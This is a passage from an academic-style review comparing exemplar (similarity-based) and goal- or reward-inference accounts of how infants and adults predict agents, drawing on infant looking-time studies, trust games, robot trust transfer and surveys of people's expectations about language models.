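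Infants have seen many things move before an experiment, and their memories of those movements could explain the results without any inference about goals. Suppose an infant remembers eight everyday cases in which something went straight to a target with nothing in the way, and eight jumps from the animation. In the control group, the jumps also happened with nothing in the way. All 16 cases therefore resemble the test equally, and an exemplar model gives another jump a probability of 8/16, or 0.50.

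For infants who saw the barrier, the remembered jumps are less like the test. If the barrier reduces their similarity to 0.2, the eight jumps count for 1.6, and the probability of another jump falls to 1.6/9.6, about 0.17. The model would then predict surprise at the jump in this group and no preference in the control group, as the experiment found. The numbers are invented, but they show that the result is stronger evidence against the idea that infants expect the agent to repeat its last movement than against exemplar models in general.

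This explanation works only if circles on a screen remind infants of everyday objects. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) tested infants with animations that lacked the usual signs of life, such as self-propelled movement. Infants still expected the efficient path, so they can't have relied on the circle moving like a person or an animal. But they may have remembered balls and toys that rolled in straight lines. We can't fit an exemplar model because nobody has a record of what each infant had seen.

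Other researchers have since found sensitivity to efficiency across a range of ages. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review versions of the detour task with infants aged 6 to 12 months. Gredebäck and Melinder (2011), in *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, found that 4-month-olds' pupils widened when they saw someone feed another person irrationally, but only when the scene provided rich contextual constraints. Infants have been fed many times by 4 months, so comparison with remembered feedings is again an obvious alternative explanation.

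### The same object in a new place

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested whether infants connect a reach with its target or with its direction. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012) describe her experiment in *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*. Six-month-olds repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the hand reached either for the same object in its new place or for the other object in the original place. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other object, although it moved in the familiar direction.

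Woodward's result rules out a comparison based only on the direction of the movement. But an infant who remembers "hand goes to ball" and expects the same again would also be surprised by a reach for the other object, without having to work out anything new. The jumping circle is a better test of inference because its target stays the same and the infant has to predict a different path to it.

### Looking ahead to the old path

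*Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints* (Ganglmayer, Haupt and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011) that measured where people looked before the agent revealed its choice. Nine-month-olds and adults watched an animated cow take the longer of two paths to its goal several times because the shorter path was blocked. The shorter path then opened. On the next trial, both groups still looked ahead to the longer path, as nearest-neighbour prediction would suggest.

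After the cow had taken the short path, adults began to look ahead to it, but infants kept looking to the long one. Adults may have worked out that the short path was better, or they may have based their prediction only on the cow's most recent choice, as in the simplest of Charpentier and colleagues' imitation models. Testing a third situation, in which repeating its latest choice would be inefficient for the cow, could distinguish these explanations.

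Adults can see that a short path is quicker, so their first glance doesn't fully measure what they can infer. The same may be true of infants. Expecting the long path wasn't unreasonable either, since the cow might not have noticed the opening or might have kept to its old route out of habit.

Van Wijngaarden's *How a Cow Catches a Sheep*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Paulus and others, appears to report the infant part of this study. It also reports that the infants' looking times supported neither a preference for the frequent path nor an expectation of efficiency. Daum and colleagues note that the infants' predictions in the published study did not match their looking times. So this version of the task did not reproduce the looking-time effect found with the jumping circle, although the two animations differed in many ways.

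### Surprise afterwards without anticipation

Daum and colleagues measured both looking times and anticipatory looks in the same infants. In their version of Woodward's experiment, 24 nine-month-olds watched a fish swim behind a disc and come out beside either a toy duck or a toy turtle. It went to the same toy eight times, and then the toys swapped places. Infants looked longer when the fish went to the new toy, which suggested that they expected it to go to the old one. But while the fish was behind the disc, they did not look ahead to the old toy. If they looked ahead to either side, it was the side where the fish had come out before.

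The gaze result depends on only the first test trial from each infant. Daum and colleagues excluded another 19 infants, mostly because they were too fussy to complete enough trials. In a second experiment with a wider range of ages, the two measures continued to disagree until age three, after which both followed the identity of the toy.

Ganglmayer (2019) reports further tests of anticipation in two laboratories. One study included five experiments with 144 infants aged 12 months, and the other included 104 participants who were 11 months old, 32 months old or adults. The infants' gaze followed the old movement path in every experiment, whether they watched a person or an animated agent. These larger studies make Cannon and Woodward's earlier finding that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the correct goal seem less reliable.

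The measures may disagree because looking ahead to the right place requires an infant to work out the agent's next move before it happens, while being surprised afterwards only requires noticing something odd about the completed action. Teglas and Bonatti (2016), in *Infants anticipate probabilistic but not deterministic outcomes*, point out that infants may be surprised by an event without having anticipated anything. The infants who saw the needless jump may have realised that it was needless only after the circle had made it. That would still show some understanding of goals, but not that they had used a goal to predict what the circle would do.

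Time may also matter. Daum's fish was out of sight for less than a second, and a look counted as predictive only if it began before the fish reappeared or less than 0.2 seconds afterwards. Looking time could be measured for up to a minute. Daum and colleagues suggest another explanation, that early looks depend mainly on a brain pathway that processes location, while longer looks depend on one that processes identity. They call this speculation, and their data can't test it because they recorded only where and how long infants looked.

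### When the usual path is broken

In the cow experiment, the agent could still take its old path. Ganglmayer and colleagues blocked the old path. Their 181 participants were 2-year-olds, 5-year-olds, younger adults and adults in their 60s and 70s. Everyone saw a cow go to a sheep five times, always by the same one of two equally long paths. Then a piece of that path vanished, and the cow stopped and looked at the gap while a voice said the path was no longer passable.

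When the cow next disappeared behind the screen that hid the fork, both groups of adults looked ahead to the intact path, but the 2-year-olds and 5-year-olds looked to the broken one. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation here than for Daum's infants, because the cow never reappeared and the film continued for several seconds. But some of the children's looks may have reflected interest in the vanished piece of path rather than a prediction of where the cow would go.

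Ganglmayer and colleagues also piloted the films with 14 other children aged 3 to 6. When asked which path the cow could take, 13 answered correctly. This suggests that children of this age can use the gap when they think about their answer, even if they don't use it when they look quickly. However, the pilot group had seen the cow take each path once, instead of the same path five times. Asking the question after five identical trips would show whether repetition affects children's answers as well as their gaze.

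The 5-year-olds' failure is surprising because Daum's 3-year-olds looked ahead to the old toy in its new place. The tasks may require different things. A child can predict where the fish will go by remembering which toy it visits, but a child who remembers that the cow goes to the sheep still has to compare the routes to predict which one it will take.

Huang's combined model could explain why adults looked to the old path in one cow study and the new path in the other. When the usual path breaks, reward inference rules it out, and remembered examples allow the other path because the introductory films had shown the cow once on each. In the earlier study, if adults had never seen the cow on the short path, the model would give that path no weight until they saw the cow take it. They would then switch after a single example, as they did. Nobody has fitted the model to these data, though, and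 a simpler rule would also work, in which people expect the cow to repeat its last observed choice unless that choice has become impossible.

### Testing machines on infants' expectations

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests machines on questions from the infant experiments, including whether they understand that agents move efficiently towards their goals. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes the format. A program sees eight trials that show how an agent behaves, then judges whether a test trial is plausible given those examples. Its score depends on how it rates that trial relative to a matching one. A program could solve some of the five sets of tasks just by expecting an agent to seek the same object again.

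| Task set | What the observer should expect | Is "same object again" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | An agent seeks the object it sought before | Yes |
| Multi-agent | Different agents prefer different objects | Yes, with separate memories for each agent |
| Inaccessible goals | An agent seeks an object it can reach over one it can't | No |
| Efficiency | An agent takes an efficient route, unless it has behaved otherwise | No |
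| Instrumental actions | An agent takes the steps needed to reach its goal | No |

A program's average score over all five sets could therefore hide which strategy it uses. The efficiency tasks separate the strategies best, particularly because they include the exception for agents that have behaved inefficiently, like the one the control group saw in the jumping-circle experiment.

The 2022 paper applies a Bayesian model with separate levels for agents and trials, so it can use all of an agent's earlier trials to judge its next one without assuming that other agents have the same preferences. If the model succeeds, that would show that inferring goals is sufficient for the tasks. To find out whether it is necessary, researchers would also need to test an exemplar model that compares the positions of objects and obstacles as well as the agent's movements.

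The benchmark's scoring is closer to looking time than to anticipatory gaze, because a program judges a trial that already shows the agent's action. A program could recognise a wasteful detour without being able to work out the best route in advance. Researchers could test prediction directly by stopping each test trial before the agent moves and having the program predict its path. They could also record infants' gaze at the same moment and compare it with the program's prediction.

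## Generalising by resemblance about strangers, robots and language models

In the infant experiments, the agent usually stayed the same while its surroundings changed. People also form expectations about agents they have never met and tasks they have never seen an agent attempt. In several studies, these expectations depended on how closely the new agent or task resembled a familiar one, as an exemplar model would predict. But most of these studies didn't measure predictions about what an agent would choose to do.

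Someone who hires a courier to move a piano might wonder which route the courier will take (choice of action), whether they are strong enough to get it up the stairs (ability), and whether they will steal it (trustworthiness). Reward inference is a theory of how people predict choices. It can also account for predictions about stealing, since an observer can infer from one theft that the courier values money above honesty. It is much less useful for predicting strength. A courier who drops the piano wasn't trying to drop it, so an observer learns almost nothing about their objective from the accident.

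None of the studies below tested a similarity account against one in which people infer the agent's objective, so their similarity effects don't show that people failed to infer it.

### Strangers who look like an earlier partner

In a *trust game*, one player decides whether to give money to another. The amount grows when it is handed over, and the second player either shares it or keeps it all. In *Stimulus generalization as a mechanism for learning to trust* (2018), FeldmanHall and colleagues had people play with three partners, one highly trustworthy, one highly untrustworthy and one in between. The participants then chose partners for another game from a set of strangers. They weren't told that the researchers had made each stranger's face by blending an earlier partner's face with an unfamiliar one.

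Participants preferred strangers who resembled the trustworthy partner and avoided those who resembled the untrustworthy one. The effect weakened as the resemblance decreased, until choices were near their baseline, a pattern psychologists call a *generalisation gradient*. A second experiment, conducted in a brain scanner, produced the same pattern.

An exemplar model predicts such a gradient. Suppose the three partners share on 90%, 50% and 10% of rounds, and a stranger has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the last two. If the stranger's similarity to the trustworthy partner is 1, the model predicts a $(0.9+0.1+0.02)/1.4$, or 0.73, chance of sharing. The chance falls to 0.63 at a similarity of 0.5, and to 0.50, the average for the three partners, at a similarity of 0.2.

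*Value generalization in human avoidance learning* notes that uncertainty about which stimulus one is looking at can produce a gradient on its own. A participant who sometimes mistakes a close blend for the old partner will treat it like the old partner, even without believing that people who look alike behave alike.

Participants may also have inferred an objective, for example that the untrustworthy partner cared only about money, and assumed that anyone with a similar face shared it. Changing the payoffs could test this. If the new game paid a bonus that made sharing more profitable than keeping everything, a participant who thinks the stranger wants money should trust them, while one who simply associates the face with being cheated should still stay away.

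Strangers can resemble each other by belonging to the same group, as well as by looking alike. *Member-to-member generalisation in trust* describes trust games in which people changed how they treated new partners after dealing with other members of those partners' group. They generalised more from negative interactions that seemed unexpected. In one of the two studies, people who strongly distrusted the other group changed more after an interaction that contradicted their expectations.

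Bayesian inference would produce this effect of surprise, because unlikely events carry more information, but so would an exemplar model. Suppose someone remembers ten equally relevant encounters with a group, two of them fair. Another fair encounter raises the predicted chance of fairness from 0.20 to 0.27, while another unfair one lowers it only to 0.18.

These studies also don't explain why people compare faces or groups rather than, say, clothes. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010) describe a long-standing view that people generalise from categories using informal theories about causes, not just overall similarity. Such theories may be easier to apply to a robot, because an object's shape fairly clearly affects whether the robot can pick it up, while its colour probably doesn't.

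### Trust that spreads between a robot's tasks

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how people's trust in a robot's ability to do one task changes when they see it succeed or fail at another. They recruited 32 people. One part of the study used a real robot that picked up household objects and moved around a room, and the other used a virtual-reality self-driving car that parked and handled junctions.

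Participants first sorted 12 tasks by category and difficulty. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to perform three of the tasks, watched it attempt two others, and then rated the three again. The two tasks it attempted had the same category and difficulty level, and the robot either succeeded at both or failed at both.

After the household demonstrations, trust in a task from the same category differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task from the other category. Demonstrations also changed trust in tasks from both categories, but more within the same category. The driving results were similar. Sorting the tasks may have encouraged people to think in categories, but their explanations also mentioned more specific similarities. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because the can was shaped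 like the soda bottle the robot had already picked up.

After people saw the car succeed, their trust spread more to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their trust in an easier task differed from their trust in the demonstrated one by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for a harder task. Soh and colleagues report the same effect for household tasks, but their printed averages (2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones) show the opposite, so the two numbers are probably swapped. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant. Similarity alone doesn't explain why trust spread more in one direction, because two tasks are equally similar whichever one the observer sees first, so people must also have been using their beliefs about difficulty.

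### A Gaussian-process model of trust

The researchers modelled these changes with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Each task $x$ has a hidden score $f(x)$, and the higher the score, the more likely the observer thinks the robot is to succeed. The observer doesn't know the scores but expects similar tasks to have similar ones. The similarity between tasks $x$ and $x'$ is

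$$k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^\top M(x-x')}.$$

Here each task is a list of numbers, and the matrix $M$, which the researchers fitted to the data, determines which differences between the lists matter. When the robot succeeds, Bayes' rule raises that task's score and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tasks.

For example, suppose the observer initially gives the robot a 0.5 chance of success at every task, and the noise in its performance has the same variance as the observer's uncertainty about each score. After one success, the predicted chance of success at another task with similarity $k$ is

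$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{k}{2}.$$

This gives 0.67 for the same task, 0.63 for a task with similarity 0.8, and 0.53 for a task with similarity 0.2. An ordinary exemplar model with only this one success in memory would predict success at every task, because the similarity cancels out of the ratio. The Gaussian process's prediction instead returns to the observer's initial trust when a task is unfamiliar.

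Since $k$ is symmetric, this basic version can't explain the effect of difficulty, so the researchers let initial trust vary between tasks. In the more accurate of two methods, they gave the model invented earlier experiences, one good and one bad, and fitted these to the data.

They also tested several other models. One predicted constant trust, and another used a single level of trust that rose or fell for all tasks together. A recurrent neural network learned from the data how trust changes, and a hybrid added a neural correction to the Gaussian process. The table gives each model's average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

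| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New task, household | New task, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | .249 | .266 | .273 | .284 |
| Single changing level of trust | .182 | .208 | .195 | .222 |
| Basic Gaussian process | .175 | .208 | .174 | .207 |
| Gaussian process with earlier experiences | .161 | .176 | .164 | .186 |
| Neural network | .173 | .175 | .166 | .174 |
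| Hybrid | .158 | .172 | .156 | .163 |

An error of .16 is about one point on the seven-point scale. For new people, the basic Gaussian process predicted hardly better than a model with a single level of trust, with standard errors of about .01. Most of the improvement came from adding the earlier experiences. The errors also include ratings from before the demonstrations, so some of this improvement may reflect better predictions of people's initial trust in the robot rather than of how trust spread. The direct comparison of ratings is therefore better evidence for an effect of similarity than the model comparison.

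The models measured similarity from the words in each task's description, which can produce implausible predictions. Given that the robot had navigated around obstacles, one model predicted trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon", although people know that getting to the moon takes more than avoiding obstacles.

Participants saw the robot fail only because it was unable to do something, such as grasp an object or stay on the road, never because it pursued the wrong objective. Soh and colleagues leave trust in a robot's intentions to later work, and cite Huang's research on policies as an example of what that work would cover.

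### What one answer reveals about a language model

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked a similar question about language models. Each survey respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. They didn't name the model.

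For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where it would, and used its predictions to choose more of the survey questions. BERT's predictions were that people would change their beliefs, on average, 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one.

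The researchers compared predictors of whether people's beliefs would change on 492 new pairs of questions. Each predictor's score was the probability that it would rank a pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.50. A predictor that used only whether the model had answered the earlier question correctly scored 0.60. Adding whether the questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which used the text of both questions, reached 0.81. This suggests that people notice connections more specific than the subject label. But the researchers took the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of BERT's earlier predictions, which favours BERT and probably makes people look more predictable than they are on ordinary questions.

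BERT's predictions also suggest that difficulty affects how people generalise. It predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly change people's beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. As with the robots, a symmetric measure of similarity can't explain this.

Mistaken generalisations can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who tries both might use the first only for arithmetic and get every answer right, but trust the second with all three kinds of problem and get the single-variable ones wrong.

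Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models from 2023, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring .569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest, at .379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at .392.

At that weighting, a model's score is almost exactly 1 minus people's average confidence on the questions it got wrong. So people would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. The ranking supports the researchers' point that better models can encourage overconfidence, but the difference is tiny, and developers have long since replaced these models.

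A smaller experiment compared generalising about language models with generalising about people. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a human or a model had written them. Their confidence predicted how the humans did on other questions better than it predicted how the models did. Since respondents didn't know who had answered, this suggests that the same way of generalising works better for people than for models.

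### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for humans. They call this *human projection*. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it.

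Another 222 people then predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on these problems, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. Both groups earned more for accurate predictions. Raux (*Human learning about AI performance*, 2023) registered an experiment of this kind that began in November 2023, so the predictions probably date from about a year after ChatGPT's release.

When a problem was 10 percentage points harder for people, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2. The correct adjustment was 10 points for a person, by the definition of difficulty, and close to zero for ChatGPT. Participants therefore distinguished between the two, but they still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder.

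The researchers explain this with a model in which observers infer a hidden level of ability. Suppose an observer thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong AI would solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak AI would solve 70% and 10%. Bayes' rule then gives the following beliefs after one problem.

| What the observer sees | Probability that the AI is strong |
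|---|---|
| It fails an easy problem | 0.14 |
| It fails a hard problem | 0.31 |
| It solves an easy problem | 0.58 |
| It solves a hard problem | 0.86 |

Participants followed this pattern, losing more confidence when the AI failed a problem that people find easy and gaining more when it solved one that people find hard. The model also accounts for the lopsided effect of the colour question. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that beliefs spread from mathematics to physics but not to literature because people see the abilities for mathematics and physics as more closely related.

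People can therefore appear to generalise by similarity when they are inferring a hidden cause. The calculation has the same form as reward inference, except that it infers ability instead of an objective. But it doesn't predict what the AI will choose to do, so it can't show whether people infer objectives.

It is unclear how closely people think an AI's abilities are connected. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect them to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. That seems hard to reconcile with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, where respondents didn't change their estimates for most pairs of questions. This may be because a single answer is weak evidence and respondents don't bother to adjust an estimate by a point or two.

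In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave people much more evidence. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were blue and half green. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use humans for blue problems and the AI for green ones.

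When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did ($p=.016$), and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73% ($p=.046$). Inferring one general level of ability would mislead people here, because an AI that is much better at green problems would seem likely to be better at blue ones too. Someone who just remembered how the humans and the AI had done on each colour, and expected the same again, could have found the best policy.

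In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to what a reasonable person might have said. For example, if asked which car seat to buy, explaining where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than recommending a brand of baby food. The less reasonable mistakes lowered people's estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen the less reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use the chatbot, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on beliefs.

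### Predicting what a language model will choose

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made choices in a series of decision problems and predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to the average human choice than to what GPT-4o actually chose. The researchers call this *anthropomorphic projection*.

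One explanation is that people have seen many humans make choices but have seen few language models do so, so the most similar cases they remember are human ones. But reward inference could produce the same predictions. If people assume that an AI acting for a user tries to get what the user wants, and that most users want what most people want, they should expect it to choose as people do. If so, they used an objective to predict GPT-4o's choices but misjudged how well it pursued that objective.

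An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by first showing people some of the AI's own choices. Suppose the AI chooses a 50% chance of winning 100 points over a guaranteed 40, where most people would take the 40. The participants then predict its choice between the same gamble and a different guaranteed amount.

| Certain amount | Expects the AI to repeat its choice | Expects a typical human choice | Infers that the AI maximises average points |
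|---|---|---|---|
| 45 points | gamble | certain amount | gamble |
| 90 points | gamble | certain amount | certain amount |

The two predictions together would show which of these approaches a participant was using. A participant could also infer that the AI enjoys gambling, so the experimenter would have to include a choice that rules this out, such as the AI turning down a gamble with a low average payoff.

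## Whether the two strategies can be told apart

A transfer test like the one with the gamble is easy to design when one observer expects the agent to repeat its last choice and another works out its exact objective. But people can do more with remembered examples than expect them to be repeated, and someone who infers an agent's objective may still expect the same action again, which makes the strategies harder to tell apart. In some cases, the two strategies are the same calculation.

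### Remembered examples as samples

Shi, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference*, write the exemplar model in a more general form, where each stored example $x_j$ has a value $f_j$ and $s$ is its similarity to the new case $x$:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_j f_j\,s(x,x_j)}{\sum_j s(x,x_j)}.$$

To predict whether a robot will take a detour, set $f_j$ to 1 for the maps where it did and 0 for the rest.

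Statisticians use nearly the same formula to approximate Bayesian inference when the exact calculation would take too long. They draw random samples from the prior and weight each one by its likelihood, the probability of the observation if that sample were the truth:

$$E[f\mid x]\approx\frac{\sum_j f_j\,p(x\mid x_j)}{\sum_j p(x\mid x_j)}.$$

The two formulas match if the stored examples resemble a random sample from the prior and similarity is proportional to likelihood. The first condition is plausible if people remember whatever they happen to come across.

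Suppose an observer glances at a map and estimates that a detour round the mud will take the robot 10 extra steps, though such estimates are often off by a few steps. The observer remembers three maps, where the detour took 8, 10 and 13 extra steps. The robot took the detour on the first two and went through the mud on the third. If the probabilities that these maps would look like 10-step maps are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the predicted chance of a detour is $(0.2+0.4)/(0.2+0.4+0.1)$, or about 0.86. The arithmetic is the same whether we call the three weights similarities or likelihoods.

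This observer has made a Bayesian inference about the map, but not about the robot's objective. To infer the objective, they need to store something other than situations and actions. Shi and colleagues extend their result to stored hypotheses, and a remembered agent whose objective the observer knows could serve as one. Each memory then holds an objective, weighted by the probability that an agent with that objective would have behaved as the new agent did. This weight is no longer a natural measure of similarity.

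Suppose the observer knows three robots and their penalties for mud, and sees a new robot take a detour of 2 extra steps. In the maximum-entropy model, a robot with mud penalty $m$ takes a detour of $k$ extra steps with probability $1/(1+e^{-(m-k)})$.

| Mud penalty of the remembered robot | Chance it would take the 2-step detour (its weight) | Chance it would take a 10-step detour |
|---|---|---|
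| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.40, so the observer gives the new robot a 40% chance of taking a 10-step detour. This calculation is reward inference with only three memories. An observer who had instead met robots with penalties of 1, 3 and 6 would put the chance at 1%.

The reward-inference half of Huang's combined model has the same form. Its viewer weights 1,000 candidate cars by how well each explains the examples. If the viewer had ridden in all those cars, we could just as well call the model an exemplar model. The observer with three robots might not need to plan, because they could fill in both columns of the table by remembering how often each robot went round on similar maps. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) propose a model of this general kind, in which an observer comes to understand other agents' minds from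 stored instances of their behaviour.

A small number of memories works well only when the evidence is fairly weak. If the new robot had taken a 10-step detour, the remembered robot with a penalty of 12 would have 98% of the weight, and the observer would be relying almost entirely on a single memory. Shi and colleagues' simulations show that a few dozen stored hypotheses can still be enough. One simulation used a task in which people saw numbers such as 60, 80, 10 and 30, and judged which other numbers belonged to the same set. A model with 50 stored hypotheses gave answers similar to people's, whereas the full Bayesian model uses 6,412 hypotheses. But none of the five tasks they simulated involved predicting an agent.

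### Similarity and rules in function learning

In *function learning*, people learn the relationship between two quantities, such as how far a driver presses the accelerator and how fast the car speeds up. According to *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"* (Schulz, 2019), Carroll's first experiments in 1963 were meant to show that people don't simply respond to something new as they did to the closest thing they had met before. Later theories held either that people learn a rule, such as a straight line, or that they expect similar inputs to have similar outputs.

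Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, show that these can be two ways of writing the same calculation. Suppose a driver believes that acceleration is proportional to pedal pressure, so $y=bx$, and starts with a normal prior for $b$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Observations have noise with variance 1. Pressing the pedal by 2 units gives an acceleration of 4. A driver who learns the rule estimates $b$ as

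$$\frac{2\times 4}{2^2+1}=1.6,$$

and so expects an acceleration of 8 from pressing by 5 units. A driver who uses similarity never estimates $b$. They define the similarity of two pressures as $xx'$ and multiply the remembered acceleration by

$$\frac{5\times 2}{2\times 2+1}=2,$$

which also gives 8. The similarity version is a Gaussian process, the kind of model that Soh and colleagues used for trust in robots. As long as the output is a weighted sum with normally distributed weights, every prior over functions has a matching similarity measure, and every valid similarity measure has a matching prior.

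This "similarity" has little to do with resemblance: a pressure of 2 has a similarity of 4 to itself but 10 to a pressure of 5. With a more ordinary measure that fades with distance, such as $e^{-(x-x')^2}$, the driver would expect an acceleration of almost zero at 5 units, because their starting guess was zero. Predictions well outside the range of the examples can therefore reveal which kind of similarity someone uses.

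People's extrapolations may not clearly reveal which strategy they use, because a similarity measure that fades slowly can follow a trend for some distance. One version of Lucas and colleagues' model used only similarity that fades with distance. Its extrapolations correlated at .92 or higher with people's average extrapolations for linear, exponential and quadratic functions. A version that also included explicit linear and quadratic rules correlated at only .51 for the quadratic function. Lucas and colleagues don't claim that their model identifies the mental process behind people's answers.

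### Why planning limits the parallel

The equivalence depends on the output being a weighted sum. The total reward of a fixed route is a weighted sum of its features, so an observer could learn to score routes by either method. The agent's choice of route is not a weighted sum, because the agent compares routes and takes the best. A tiny change in one weight can therefore switch its choice, while a large change in another may make no difference.

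Suppose a robot's mud penalty is equally likely to be 4 or 14, and avoiding the mud takes 10 extra steps. The robot would cross if the penalty were 4 and detour if it were 14, so an observer should predict a 50% chance of a detour. An observer who used the average penalty of 9 would wrongly predict that the robot will cross. The observer can use the average to predict how much reward the robot would lose by crossing, but not whether it will cross.

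In a very simple task, comparison with examples can still reproduce reward inference exactly. Suppose the robot went round the mud when the detour took 2 or 4 extra steps, and went through when it would have taken 14. An observer who has never thought about penalties might assume that the chance of a detour falls evenly from 1 at 4 steps to 0 at 14, which gives 0.40 at 10 steps. An observer using reward inference gets the same answer if they consider every penalty between 4 and 14 equally likely. A test that changes only the length of the detour can't distinguish reward inference from careful interpolation between remembered maps.

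The match between the two strategies depends on there being only one unknown penalty and one quantity that matters. When a car trades off speed, distance, braking and turning, the observer has no single scale on which to order the examples.

### When the old action is the right forecast

An observer who thinks carefully about an agent may still expect it to repeat itself, because people often act from habit. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people allow for this. In one experiment, 264 people watched a commuter take the shortest route home either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. Of those who saw two trips, 94% expected the commuter to take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who saw eight, and the two groups' ratings differed significantly ($p<.01$).

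People may have underestimated how much the commuter would act from habit. Gershman and colleagues cite a navigation study in which most participants, after nine repetitions of a virtual maze, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. The few people who expected the commuter to keep to the old route may therefore have made a reasonable prediction.

The effect of repetition has possible explanations other than habit. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that observers may become more confident that the commuter prefers the old route, or may think that people grow attached to what is familiar. An observer who predicts from examples would also have more trips along the old route to remember.

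In a follow-up, 51 people estimated how likely "Bob" was to take a new shortcut after commuting for between 5 and 100 days. The instructions explained that he might miss it out of habit. The predicted chance that he would keep to his old route rose with the number of days, from about 0.3 to about 0.5. But when 33 other people answered without any mention of habit, the number of days had no significant effect ($p=.47$). The first group had also read that the strength of habit might change with the number of trips, and then saw the numbers in increasing order, so the instructions may have suggested the answer.

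People relied more on habit in a story about door knobs. A man starts a new job and learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his door knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. So people leaned slightly towards expecting the mistake, even though he had been warned. (The 41 is only just below the midpoint. Gershman and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of .034, so a two-sided test would give about .07.)

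In another experiment, the man either turned the knob at once or hesitated first. If his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average prediction was 33 when he acted at once and 64 when he hesitated ($p<.001$). His history was the same in both versions, so the participants were not just comparing the new door with his old ones. They seem to have considered whether he was thinking about what he was doing, although they may also have remembered other people acting in a hurry.

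In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) argue that judgements like this are common. Across two studies with 4,528 people, participants reported that others acted automatically in many of their daily interactions, and they quickly and consistently identified such behaviour in short videos. Someone who thinks an agent is following a script has no goal to infer. The passengers in Huang's study who expected another merge ahead might have thought the car was running a fixed routine.

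An observer may predict a repeat of a remembered example to save their own effort, or because they believe the agent is saving effort. An experimenter could separate these explanations by putting the observer under time pressure while describing the agent as careful and unhurried. Time pressure should make observers predict repeats more often if they do so because planning takes them too long. If they are reasoning about the agent's habits, its lack of hurry should lead them to expect a new plan.

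### Treating an action as its own goal

An observer who repeats an action might have inferred that the action itself is the goal. Uchiyama's short conceptual paper *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) describes imitation as recoding an observed action into a new goal in itself, an idea he credits to earlier work by Lyons and colleagues and by Schachner and Carey. He gives the example of someone posting a letter. Ordinary goal inference fails for an observer who has never heard of a postal service, because the purpose isn't among the goals they know. They can still imitate the action without searching for a purpose.

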